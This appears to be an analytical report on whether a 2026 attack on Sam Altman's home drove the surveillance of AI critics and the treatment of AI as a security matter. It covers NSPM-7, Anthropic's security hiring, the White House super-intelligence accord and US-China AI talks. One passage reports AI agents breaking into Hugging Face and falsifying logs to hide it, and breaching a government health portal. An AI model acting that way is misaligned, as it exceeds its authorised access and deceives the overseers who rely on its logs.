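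Existing powers could still do a lot of harm to a small campaign group. Suppose a bank sends the Treasury a suspicious activity report about a group's donations and then closes its account. The law forbids the bank to tell the group about the report, so the group might never learn whether the government played any part in the closure. This makes the financial part of the repression chain especially hard to test.

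Stop AI is more exposed to NSPM-7 than PauseAI is, because its members block doors and trespass is on the list of priorities. A fair reading of the list would exclude sit-ins, which aren't normally considered terrorist acts, but when the FBI investigated Greenpeace, it classified civil disobedience under "Acts of Terrorism". PauseAI obeys the law, so an official who wanted to investigate it would have to argue that its warnings about extinction radicalise people for the purpose of violence. Its rules against even discussing violence are good evidence against that claim.

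### How officials have used NSPM-7

On 4 December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent all federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies instructions for carrying out the memorandum, according to Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. Local police have also taken up the memorandum's ideas. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reported that officers had accused a legal assistance group of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Senator Joseph McCarthy had targeted the same group during his campaign against alleged communists.

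In May 2026 Sebastian Gorka, Trump's counterterrorism adviser, published a national strategy that names violent left-wing extremists as one of the three main terrorist threats, alongside drug traffickers and Islamists. Anti-technology extremism is not one of the three, though an official could fit some critics of AI companies under the left-wing heading. "The pause/stop crowd" that Dean Ball complained about would be harder to fit there, because its members' politics vary widely.

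Civil liberties groups think the government's real targets are its opponents. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) says that the memorandum adds nonprofits and activists to Trump's list of the "enemy within". The memorandum's text gives some support to this reading, because it names anti-capitalism and views on migration, race, gender and religion as warning signs, and many peaceful people hold those views. The administration can point out that the orders are about crimes and those who assist them. How much protection that offers depends on how loosely investigators interpret "assist".

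NSPM-7 is better evidence that violence leads to repression than anything that followed the attack on Altman's home. In that memorandum, issued about two weeks after Kirk's murder, the president ordered investigators to look at the donors and employees of organisations. He probably would have wanted this anyway, since his administration was already hostile to many of the same groups, but the murder gave him a powerful public justification.

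The memorandum also changes the likely effect of any later attack on an AI executive. Officials could investigate an AI-safety group's finances without a new law or order if they decided that an existing policy applied to the group.

### Companies that sell reports on critics

Private intelligence firms were also interested in the backlash before April 2026. Boguslaw (2026), investigating the industry for the *American Prospect*, found that the firm RANE had offered the federal energy regulator a report on "anti-technology sector sentiment" in March 2025. The proposed topics included misinformation, supply chains and regulation. Most of these are normal business concerns, and the document doesn't show that the regulator bought the report.

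RANE returned to the subject in a May 2026 webinar, where its analysts discussed protests by artists, trade unions and laid-off workers, and warned that some anti-technology and environmental groups had a history of violent extremism. In June, the investigations firm Kroll advertised intelligence on "activism" and "labor tensions" to data-centre operators. In July, a firm called Liferaft published a report on threats to AI infrastructure and executives after analysing thousands of posts.

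Liferaft warned of a shift from personal frustration to "coordinated rhetoric", and said the shift matters because it reflects how movements organise. Coordinated rhetoric is a poor sign of violence, because PauseAI volunteers coordinate their rhetoric whenever they agree on what to say to a legislator, and a lone attacker may not coordinate with anybody. Moreno-Gama's posts on PauseAI's forum were few and mostly unremarkable.

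These companies profit from fear, as bodyguard firms do, so their reports are better evidence of what customers want to buy than of growing danger. The attack on Altman's home may well have increased demand, but RANE's first offer shows that the market existed before then.

### Did Anthropic build a system to track activists?

In September 2026 the website Cybernews made a more specific accusation against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in an article headlined *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). The article appeared a day after Boguslaw published an investigation of the company's security team. Boguslaw relied mostly on job adverts, a podcast and earlier newspaper reports.

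Anthropic's job adverts confirm part of the story. Its *Protective Intelligence Specialist* advert, online by November 2025, describes a job that includes monitoring social media, investigating "persons of interest" who might threaten executives, and building relationships with the police. By June 2026 the company was also advertising for someone to run a wider intelligence programme. That advert, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, lists "activism" among the global threats to track, alongside crime and insider risk. Boguslaw quotes a third advert, from August, with similar wording and a salary of $180,000 to $230,000.

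On the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's trip to a city where activists were planning a protest. Samdesk, a company that detects risks for its clients, told his team about an hour in advance that the organisers had moved the protest forward. The team then chose another route and took the executive in through a service entrance.

Anthropic monitored lawful dissent in this case, but the consequences were mild. The protest went ahead, and the executive avoided it. A company has an obvious reason to want to know when a crowd will be outside a hotel. Keeping files on the protesters or giving their names to the police would be far more worrying.

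Anthropic reports people to the police for alleged threats. It told the *Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracks "concerning behavior" over time to notice escalation early. In one case, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told the San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing internal policy. Police did not arrest the man, who later told the *San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking.

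Reporting that message was an attempt to prevent violence, and the published accounts don't describe the man as an activist. Withholding the messages protected some of his privacy but made it harder for the police to judge whether he was serious. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* that a company could be liable if it says nothing and a crime follows. He therefore expects that as people come to hate AI companies more, the companies will report some people who shouldn't be targets.

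It is unclear whether this report to the police came before or after the attack on Altman's home. Common Dreams places it in 2025, while Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* says the man wrote to Claude on 14 August 2026 and Anthropic contacted the police five days later.

Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. After his account was published, the company denied that it was building a predictive system to monitor activists or had ever said that it was, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*. It said the team was an ordinary physical security team and that activism was one of many risks such teams watch.

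The denial is a fair reply to the headline. The adverts and the podcast show that the company watches for protests and investigates threats, but not that it has a machine that predicts crimes by activists. Still, Anthropic invited some of the criticism. Its advert lists activism alongside terrorism without distinguishing a march from an attempted break-in, and one of its security managers said on the podcast that the goal was "predictive and preventative" threat management.

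### Data sharing and critical infrastructure

Company and government monitoring of AI critics could become harder to tell apart. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy organisation, called on the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that already covers dams, hospitals and nuclear facilities. In November, Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that the designation would let AI companies and federal agencies share more information about US citizens. His unnamed sources said the designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of individual critics.

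The organisation gives different reasons. It worries about attacks that corrupt AI training data, and about a weakness in one model spreading to all the software that relies on it. These are serious problems that have little to do with activists. Boguslaw's sources could still be right about how companies would use the new status, but we would need to see the information the companies exchanged before concluding that surveillance was the main purpose.

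### What changed after April

The dates rule out the attack on Altman's home as the cause of several of the most important measures.

| Date | Measure | Could the April attack have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | RANE offers a regulator a report on hostility to technology | No |
| September 2025 | Trump signs NSPM-7 | No |
| By November 2025 | Anthropic advertises for an investigator of "persons of interest" | No |
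| December 2025 | Bondi issues instructions on NSPM-7, and the Philadelphia police circulate their bulletin | No |
| May 2026 | Gorka publishes the counterterrorism strategy | Possibly, but its three main threats have no clear link to AI |
| May to July 2026 | RANE, Kroll and Liferaft promote their services | Possibly, and Liferaft wrote about threats to AI executives |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic advertises for a head of threat intelligence | Possibly, though the advert cites the company's growth and public profile |
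| August 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for the critical infrastructure designation | Possibly, but it gives technical reasons |

The WIRED documents are harder to date. Musk left the government in May 2025, so reports on protests against his role there are probably from that year, but others could be from after the attack. To test whether the attack led to more monitoring, one could count the reports about AI critics in each month, see whether the number jumped after 10 April, and check whether the analysts mentioned Altman.

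Even a jump in monitoring after the attack on Altman's home would be hard to attribute to the attack. Opposition to data centres was growing quickly over the same period, and hundreds of local groups had formed. Police would probably have paid more attention to these groups anyway, particularly after Trump made domestic terrorism a national priority. The shots fired at Ron Gibson's door in Indianapolis four days before the attack would have given police another reason to do so. The attack is a more likely explanation for extra security around AI executives, since it was a direct warning to the companies that pay for that security.

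### AI-safety groups as targets

Neither Gizmodo's summary of the WIRED documents nor Boguslaw's report on Anthropic mentions any investigation, prosecution or seizure of assets aimed at PauseAI, Stop AI or another AI-safety group. Most of the lawful activity in the government documents is local opposition to data centres. Sam Kirchner of Stop AI was awaiting trial for blocking OpenAI's doors, but that prosecution was for civil disobedience and began months before the attack.

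In July 2026, hundreds of people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, marched in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Boguslaw argues that the protest meets the surveillance criteria of all three intelligence firms. He may be right, but he gives no evidence that any of these firms monitored the protest or that the police interfered with it.

An investigation could also be secret. The public did not get a full account of the FBI's investigations of PETA and Greenpeace members until 2010, several years after the FBI opened them. Other kinds of repression would be easier to notice. A group that lost its bank account or meeting place would know, even if it didn't know why, and would have good reason to complain publicly.

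## Treating AI as a security matter, and what that does to oversight and cooperation

By December 2026 the US director of national intelligence was leading the White House's AI task force, and the United States and China were setting up a channel to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. Advocates of the backfire claim had warned that an attack on an AI executive would put security officials in charge of AI, out of public view. The director took on his new role about six months after the attack on Sam Altman's home, which fits that warning. But he attributed the move to what AI systems had done that summer, and much of the pressure to treat AI as a security matter predated the attack.

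### How an issue becomes a security issue

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Governments don't treat every serious danger as a matter of security. Traffic kills far more people than terrorism in most rich countries, but ministers deal with it through speed limits and road design rather than emergency powers. A danger becomes a security issue, on this theory, when somebody stages it as a threat to survival and other people agree to measures that the normal rules would forbid. "Staged" doesn't mean that the danger is fake, since people can stage real dangers too. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes the book's definition, which has four parts:

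- A securitising actor declares the threat. This is usually a minister, a general or a head of government, though anybody can try.
- The referent object is whatever the threat would destroy, such as a state, a nation or an ecosystem.
- An audience has to accept the claim. It may be the voters, a parliament or a few officials with the power to act.
- Exceptional measures follow, such as secret budgets, censorship or detention without trial.

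A speech alone is only a "securitising move". The issue leaves ordinary politics only if the audience accepts the move, according to another article on E-International Relations. The same article notes that the theory's founders saw security negatively, as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics.

Scholars disagree about how the speech works. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between what people do in saying something and the effects of saying it. A judge who says "I sentence you" has passed sentence whether or not anyone in the courtroom agrees, while a lawyer who argues for mercy may or may not convince the judge. *WMD WMD WMD securitisation through ritualised incantation of ambiguous phrases* points out that the 1998 book presents securitisation as the judge's kind of act. But the book also describes a process in which an actor convinces an audience by argument,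 which is much closer to the lawyer's. If the lawyer is the better model, we need to find not only officials who use the word "security" about AI, but also whom they convinced and whether the attack helped to convince them.

Thierry Balzacq, another political scientist, argued in 2005 that the theory pays too much attention to words, because a speech's success also depends on the speaker's authority, what the audience already fears and what else is happening at the time. In later work he added that institutions can turn a subject into a security matter through everyday tools, such as databases and access rules, without any dramatic announcement.

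His criticism applies well to AI. A fire at an executive's gate will have more effect in a country whose defence officials already want control over AI than in one where they have never thought about it. Official silence also proves less than it seems to, because a government could tighten secrecy after an attack without ever mentioning it. The search for evidence therefore has to cover what happened to audits and disclosure as well as what officials said.

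### Critics as a threat and AI as an asset

A government might treat critics of AI as a threat or treat AI itself as a national asset that needs protection, and the securitisation argument conflates the two.

| | Critics of AI as a threat | AI as a national asset |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the threat | Police, intelligence analysts, politicians | Defence officials, AI companies, politicians |
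| What is at stake | Public order, executives' lives, data centres | The country's military and economic lead |
| Where the danger comes from | Extremists among the critics | Rival states, spies and saboteurs |
| Possible exceptional measures | Surveillance, terrorism charges, closed bank accounts | Secret research, limits on exports, freedom from regulation |

A government could do either without the other. It could watch every PauseAI volunteer while letting AI companies publish freely, or classify all advanced AI research while ignoring the protesters. The left-hand column includes the monitoring of critics, which began before April, and the warning in *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) against treating lawful groups as extremists. Public oversight of the technology depends more on the right-hand column.

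Prizing AI and suspecting its critics can also reinforce each other. If officials believe that the country's survival depends on its AI industry, they start to see a campaign to stop the industry as help for the enemy, and a protest outside a data centre as an attack on national strength. It is fairly clear, then, why officials who prize AI would come to suspect its critics. The backfire claim requires that suspecting the critics leads officials to prize AI, which is harder to explain.

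### From an attack to a closed laboratory

Advocates describe a path that starts with physical protection. After an attack on its chief executive, a company hires more guards and grows warier of strangers. Decent evidence supports this step, including OpenAI's precautions during the scare over Sam Kirchner and a security firm's report of rising demand.

There is very little evidence that guarding people leads companies to hide research. A model's test results don't reveal where its makers live, so staff safety is a poor reason to withhold the results. A company might still use fear as an excuse, or sincerely decide that it wants fewer visitors.

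In the United States, only the government can classify research, although advocates predict that companies would do so. A company can keep trade secrets, but if it wanted the criminal law to protect them as state secrets, it would have to persuade officials that the country was in danger. Those officials are the audience, in the 1998 book's terms, and one man's attack on a house gives them little reason to restrict who can read a technical report.

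Outside audits would suffer if companies stopped letting independent testers in. The evidence so far suggests they won't, because in September 2026 six large technology companies promised the White House they would bring in external auditors.

The danger to whistleblowers depends mostly on classification. An employee who tells a newspaper about a safety failure may lose her job and face a lawsuit. If the government had classified the research, she could go to prison for that, and would have to take her complaint to an inspector general or a congressional committee instead. Losing such public warnings would be serious, since employees are often the first to notice that something is wrong. But this is a prediction about a law that nobody has yet passed, and no evidence links the attack on Altman's home to any change in whistleblowers' rights.

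In the last step of the prediction, decisions about AI become classified. Once the important facts about a technology are secret, only people with security clearances can discuss them properly, which excludes nearly all journalists and every campaign group. The appointment of an intelligence director to lead on AI makes this somewhat more likely. It is the most visible change since April that fits the prediction, but it lacks a connection to the attack.

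### Rivalry with China, hacking and runaway agents

Three other causes could explain why the US government came to treat AI as a security matter, and each is better supported by evidence than the attack is: competition with China, the ability of new AI systems to break into computers, and a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation.

The rivalry with China is the oldest reason for treating AI as a security matter. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 "speech acts" to find out what was driving the securitisation of AI in the United States and how it affected policy. The article was submitted in November 2024, so there was evidently enough securitising language to study more than 16 months before the attack on Altman's home. An analysis of language can't prove that a speech caused a policy.

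AI companies had a commercial reason to encourage treating AI as a security matter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes their responses when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for instance, wrote that open markets and technological dynamism were best for both national security and the economy. The article argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they treat questions that could have several reasonable answers as a choice between survival and defeat. It calls the resulting case against regulation "nearly irresistible".

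That claim was too strong, at least for what followed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine the most advanced models before their release. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), he seems to have been reacting to those models' cybersecurity risks. A voluntary scheme is weak regulation, but here a security argument led to more scrutiny rather than less.

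The change also reached Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observed that English speakers usually say "safety" about things that may be faulty in themselves, such as aircraft, and "security" when they fear an attacker. It raised the concern that the new name might mean a narrower focus. A new name does not by itself establish a change in policy, but the attack cannot have caused the renaming, because it happened almost 14 months later.

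People who want tighter security at AI laboratories also tend to be worried about spies rather than arsonists. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda from July, describes AI as a strategic asset and recommends that governments make credible commitments to defend it against hostile nations. The threat from those nations is an alternative explanation for closed laboratories, and it would apply even if nobody were hostile to AI executives. The agenda also recommends technical standards that auditors can verify. More security therefore need not mean less oversight, because a laboratory can guard its models closely and still let qualified outsiders check what it does.

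Incidents involving AI agents best explain the timing of the autumn's measures. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that agents made by Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August.

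These incidents gave officials a reason to act that had nothing to do with the movement. If the attack had been an important cause, the first new measures would probably have come in April or May and focused on protecting executives or limiting what companies publish. The June order was about scrutinising models, and the most important announcements came in September and October, after a summer of incidents with agents. The attack may have added a little to a general feeling that AI had become dangerous, but without it the same measures would probably have come at about the same time.

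This is weaker evidence about what would follow a worse attack. Nobody was hurt on 10 April, and the murder of a chief executive might well lead to the emergency measures that advocates fear.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring describe it as a voluntary promise to adopt several layers of control. The companies will monitor their models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and prevent them from hacking or accessing systems they weren't meant to reach. An internal team and then an independent outsider will check that the controls work, and the board will oversee compliance.

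An order signed the same day directed the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official American documents the term now covers an ordinary chatbot, which is confusing for anyone used to the AI-safety movement's meaning. So campaigners can't take the accord's title as a sign that the government shares their fear of extinction.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, by about 1 February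 2027.

Balzacq would pay attention to that choice of leader. Intelligence officials work in secret by habit, and Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" as one of the force's tasks. But Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. That list could include an AI-safety group. If officials consulted every kind of campaigner except AI-safety groups, that would be useful evidence for the backfire claim, particularly if they acknowledged the reason.

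Clayton's stated priorities were about disclosure. In a television interview on 17 October, he said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk reported that he wants a timely way for companies to report incidents, that the force is considering making such reports mandatory, and that he cited the visa applications as an example of why. He also said he didn't want to hold the companies back. A reporting rule would give officials, though not necessarily the public, more information about AI companies.

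The latest news of the accord is from 3 December, when members of the task force met the six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
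- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have held a first meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

On paper, at least, this is the opposite of cancelling outside audits. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the reported commitments include no promise to publish the results. A company that misses a deadline would not be breaking the law. It should become clear in 2027 how much the auditors saw and whether Congress or the public can read their conclusions.

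At the same meeting, the two sides repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the codes that protect private data, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A government looking for reasons to declare an emergency could have presented those discoveries as a much more serious threat.

Officials have also had several chances to cite attacks on executives as a reason for secrecy. Crowell & Moring's summary of the summer and autumn measures, MeriTalk's report on Clayton's interview and CNA's account of the December meeting give hacking, misbehaving agents and public worry about model safety as reasons. None of the three mentions the attack on Altman's home or threats to executives. Balzacq's criticism implies that officials could have had the attack in mind without saying so, but the measures themselves don't suggest that they did, because none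 of them makes AI companies disclose less.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese president Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington in late September. After the visit, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the ministry also said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The talks could cover agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, Bessent said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

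Bessent described the plan again in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) noted that he also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences.

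Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives a vaguer account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent "security risks" and keep AI under human control. Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out, so Xi may have meant accidents, attacks or both.

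The channel will need much work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they share it. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

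Triolo also said that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Secrecy could damage cooperation, because an American official who warns China that an agent has escaped has to reveal something about what the agent can do. The more each government treats its AI as a strategic asset, the longer it will hesitate to give such a warning, and an incident involving software may not leave much time.

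Cooperation also faces more familiar obstacles. Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), while China wants the United Nations to have a central role. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the relationship. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

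### The movement's own access to China

One advocate of the backfire claim predicted that China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would immediately stop dealing with any movement linked to it. Less than six months after the attack on Altman's home, China agreed to a dialogue on AI. This does not necessarily mean the prediction failed.

But the prediction was about the movement, and no campaign group is a party to the dialogue between governments. Xi can negotiate with Trump about runaway agents and still refuse to meet anyone from PauseAI. China's foreign ministry did not need to form an opinion of PauseAI before agreeing to the talks.

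Evidence for the prediction would include Chinese scientists no longer answering campaigners' emails, organisers of unofficial meetings withdrawing invitations, or officials refusing visas without explanation. This test would work only for organisations that had met Chinese officials or researchers before April, since other groups would have no contacts to lose. It would also matter whether those officials connected the attack with the movement at all. Chinese diplomats probably paid little attention to a man with a Molotov cocktail in San Francisco.

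The same advocate made the broader prediction that violence could eliminate the slim chance of coordinated action on AI. The dialogue is evidence against a strong version of that prediction, because the two governments were still willing to discuss AI risk after the attack. However, an incident channel falls far short of the treaty campaigners want, under which both countries would stop. That treaty was already so unlikely that nobody can tell whether the attack made it less likely.

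### Arms control and the nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons are the best example for anyone who thinks securitisation could help. Governments have treated no technology more thoroughly as a security matter, and their fear of it led to agreements as well as bombs. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The next year they set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections. States do not normally let foreign inspectors into their laboratories, but many agreed because they thought survival was at stake. The exceptional measures in the 1998 theory can therefore include restraint.

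The US-China incident channel looks a little like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both followed a frightening year, and neither limits what anyone may build. One reason for optimism is that an arms control treaty followed soon after the hotline.

The earlier history is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. It is probably the closest precedent for the enforced treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky wants. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. Also in 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even someone who had never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information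 "born classified". A similar law for AI would close the laboratories to outsiders far more completely than an attack on an executive is likely to.

The secrecy came first, and the first treaty to limit testing came 17 years later, only after a near-catastrophe. Campaigners who think they have much less time than that can take little comfort from this history.

Nuclear weapons were also easier to negotiate over in some ways. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive material that other countries can detect, so each side could catch most cheating from a distance. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Training an AI system produces no fallout, and inspectors would have to enter the data centres to count the chips.

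The arms race did not end ordinary safety standards, either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces modern limits on acceptable risk to the nuclear era, when experts set them during the contest with the Soviet Union. It criticizes the use of a race with China as a reason to abandon such limits for AI. If that history is right, rivalry alone doesn't force a government to give up oversight.

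Campaigners also played a part in the test ban. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-founded a group against nuclear testing, met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963, and carried messages between him and President Kennedy. The two governments might have reached the treaty without Cousins. But if Americans had associated his group with firebombs, it is hard to imagine Kennedy trusting him to carry those messages. The prediction about China is about this kind of access, which a movement can lose even while the governments keep talking to each other.

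### Campaigners' own language of existential threat

By the 1998 definition, the AI-safety movement is itself attempting a securitising move. Yudkowsky and his colleagues declare the threat, humanity is the referent object, governments and voters are the audience, and the exceptional measure is a worldwide halt that armies would enforce. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims an existential threat in its title. Campaigners who object to securitisation in general are therefore objecting to part of their own strategy.

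They can still object to particular versions of it. Governments that see AI as a matter of survival can want opposite policies, depending on which threat they fear. A government that fears losing to China has a reason to build faster and in secret, while one that fears the AI itself has a reason to stop and admit inspectors, because its rivals won't stop unless they can check that it has.

Campaigners can also argue that their treaty would not be an emergency measure. Yudkowsky wants the force behind it to follow published rules. If legislatures debated and ratified such a treaty, they would be handling an extreme danger through ordinary politics, and the founders of the theory would have less reason to object.

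Campaigners can't control what an audience does once it is convinced. A president who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone might negotiate a halt, or he might decide that his own country should build it first, under military command. Davutoğlu's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* contrasts "unexamined securitisation" with a deliberate framework that reconciles strategic needs with democratic accountability. For campaigners, pursuing such a framework means saying now who would inspect the data centres, what the inspectors would publish and which court or parliament could overrule them, because those details are much harder to add after an emergency has begun.

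Campaigners want officials to see AI as a danger. An attack such as a firebombing makes this harder because officials can see the campaigners as the danger instead, and police and prosecutors already know how to deal with that kind of threat.

Even a carefully designed treaty would require some secrecy. Someone would have to look for hidden data centres, most obviously intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also learn things that could help a thief copy a model, so they would have to keep some of what they saw confidential, as nuclear inspectors do. An enforced halt would therefore give security officials a larger role in AI, and its advocates could negotiate only over who oversees those officials.
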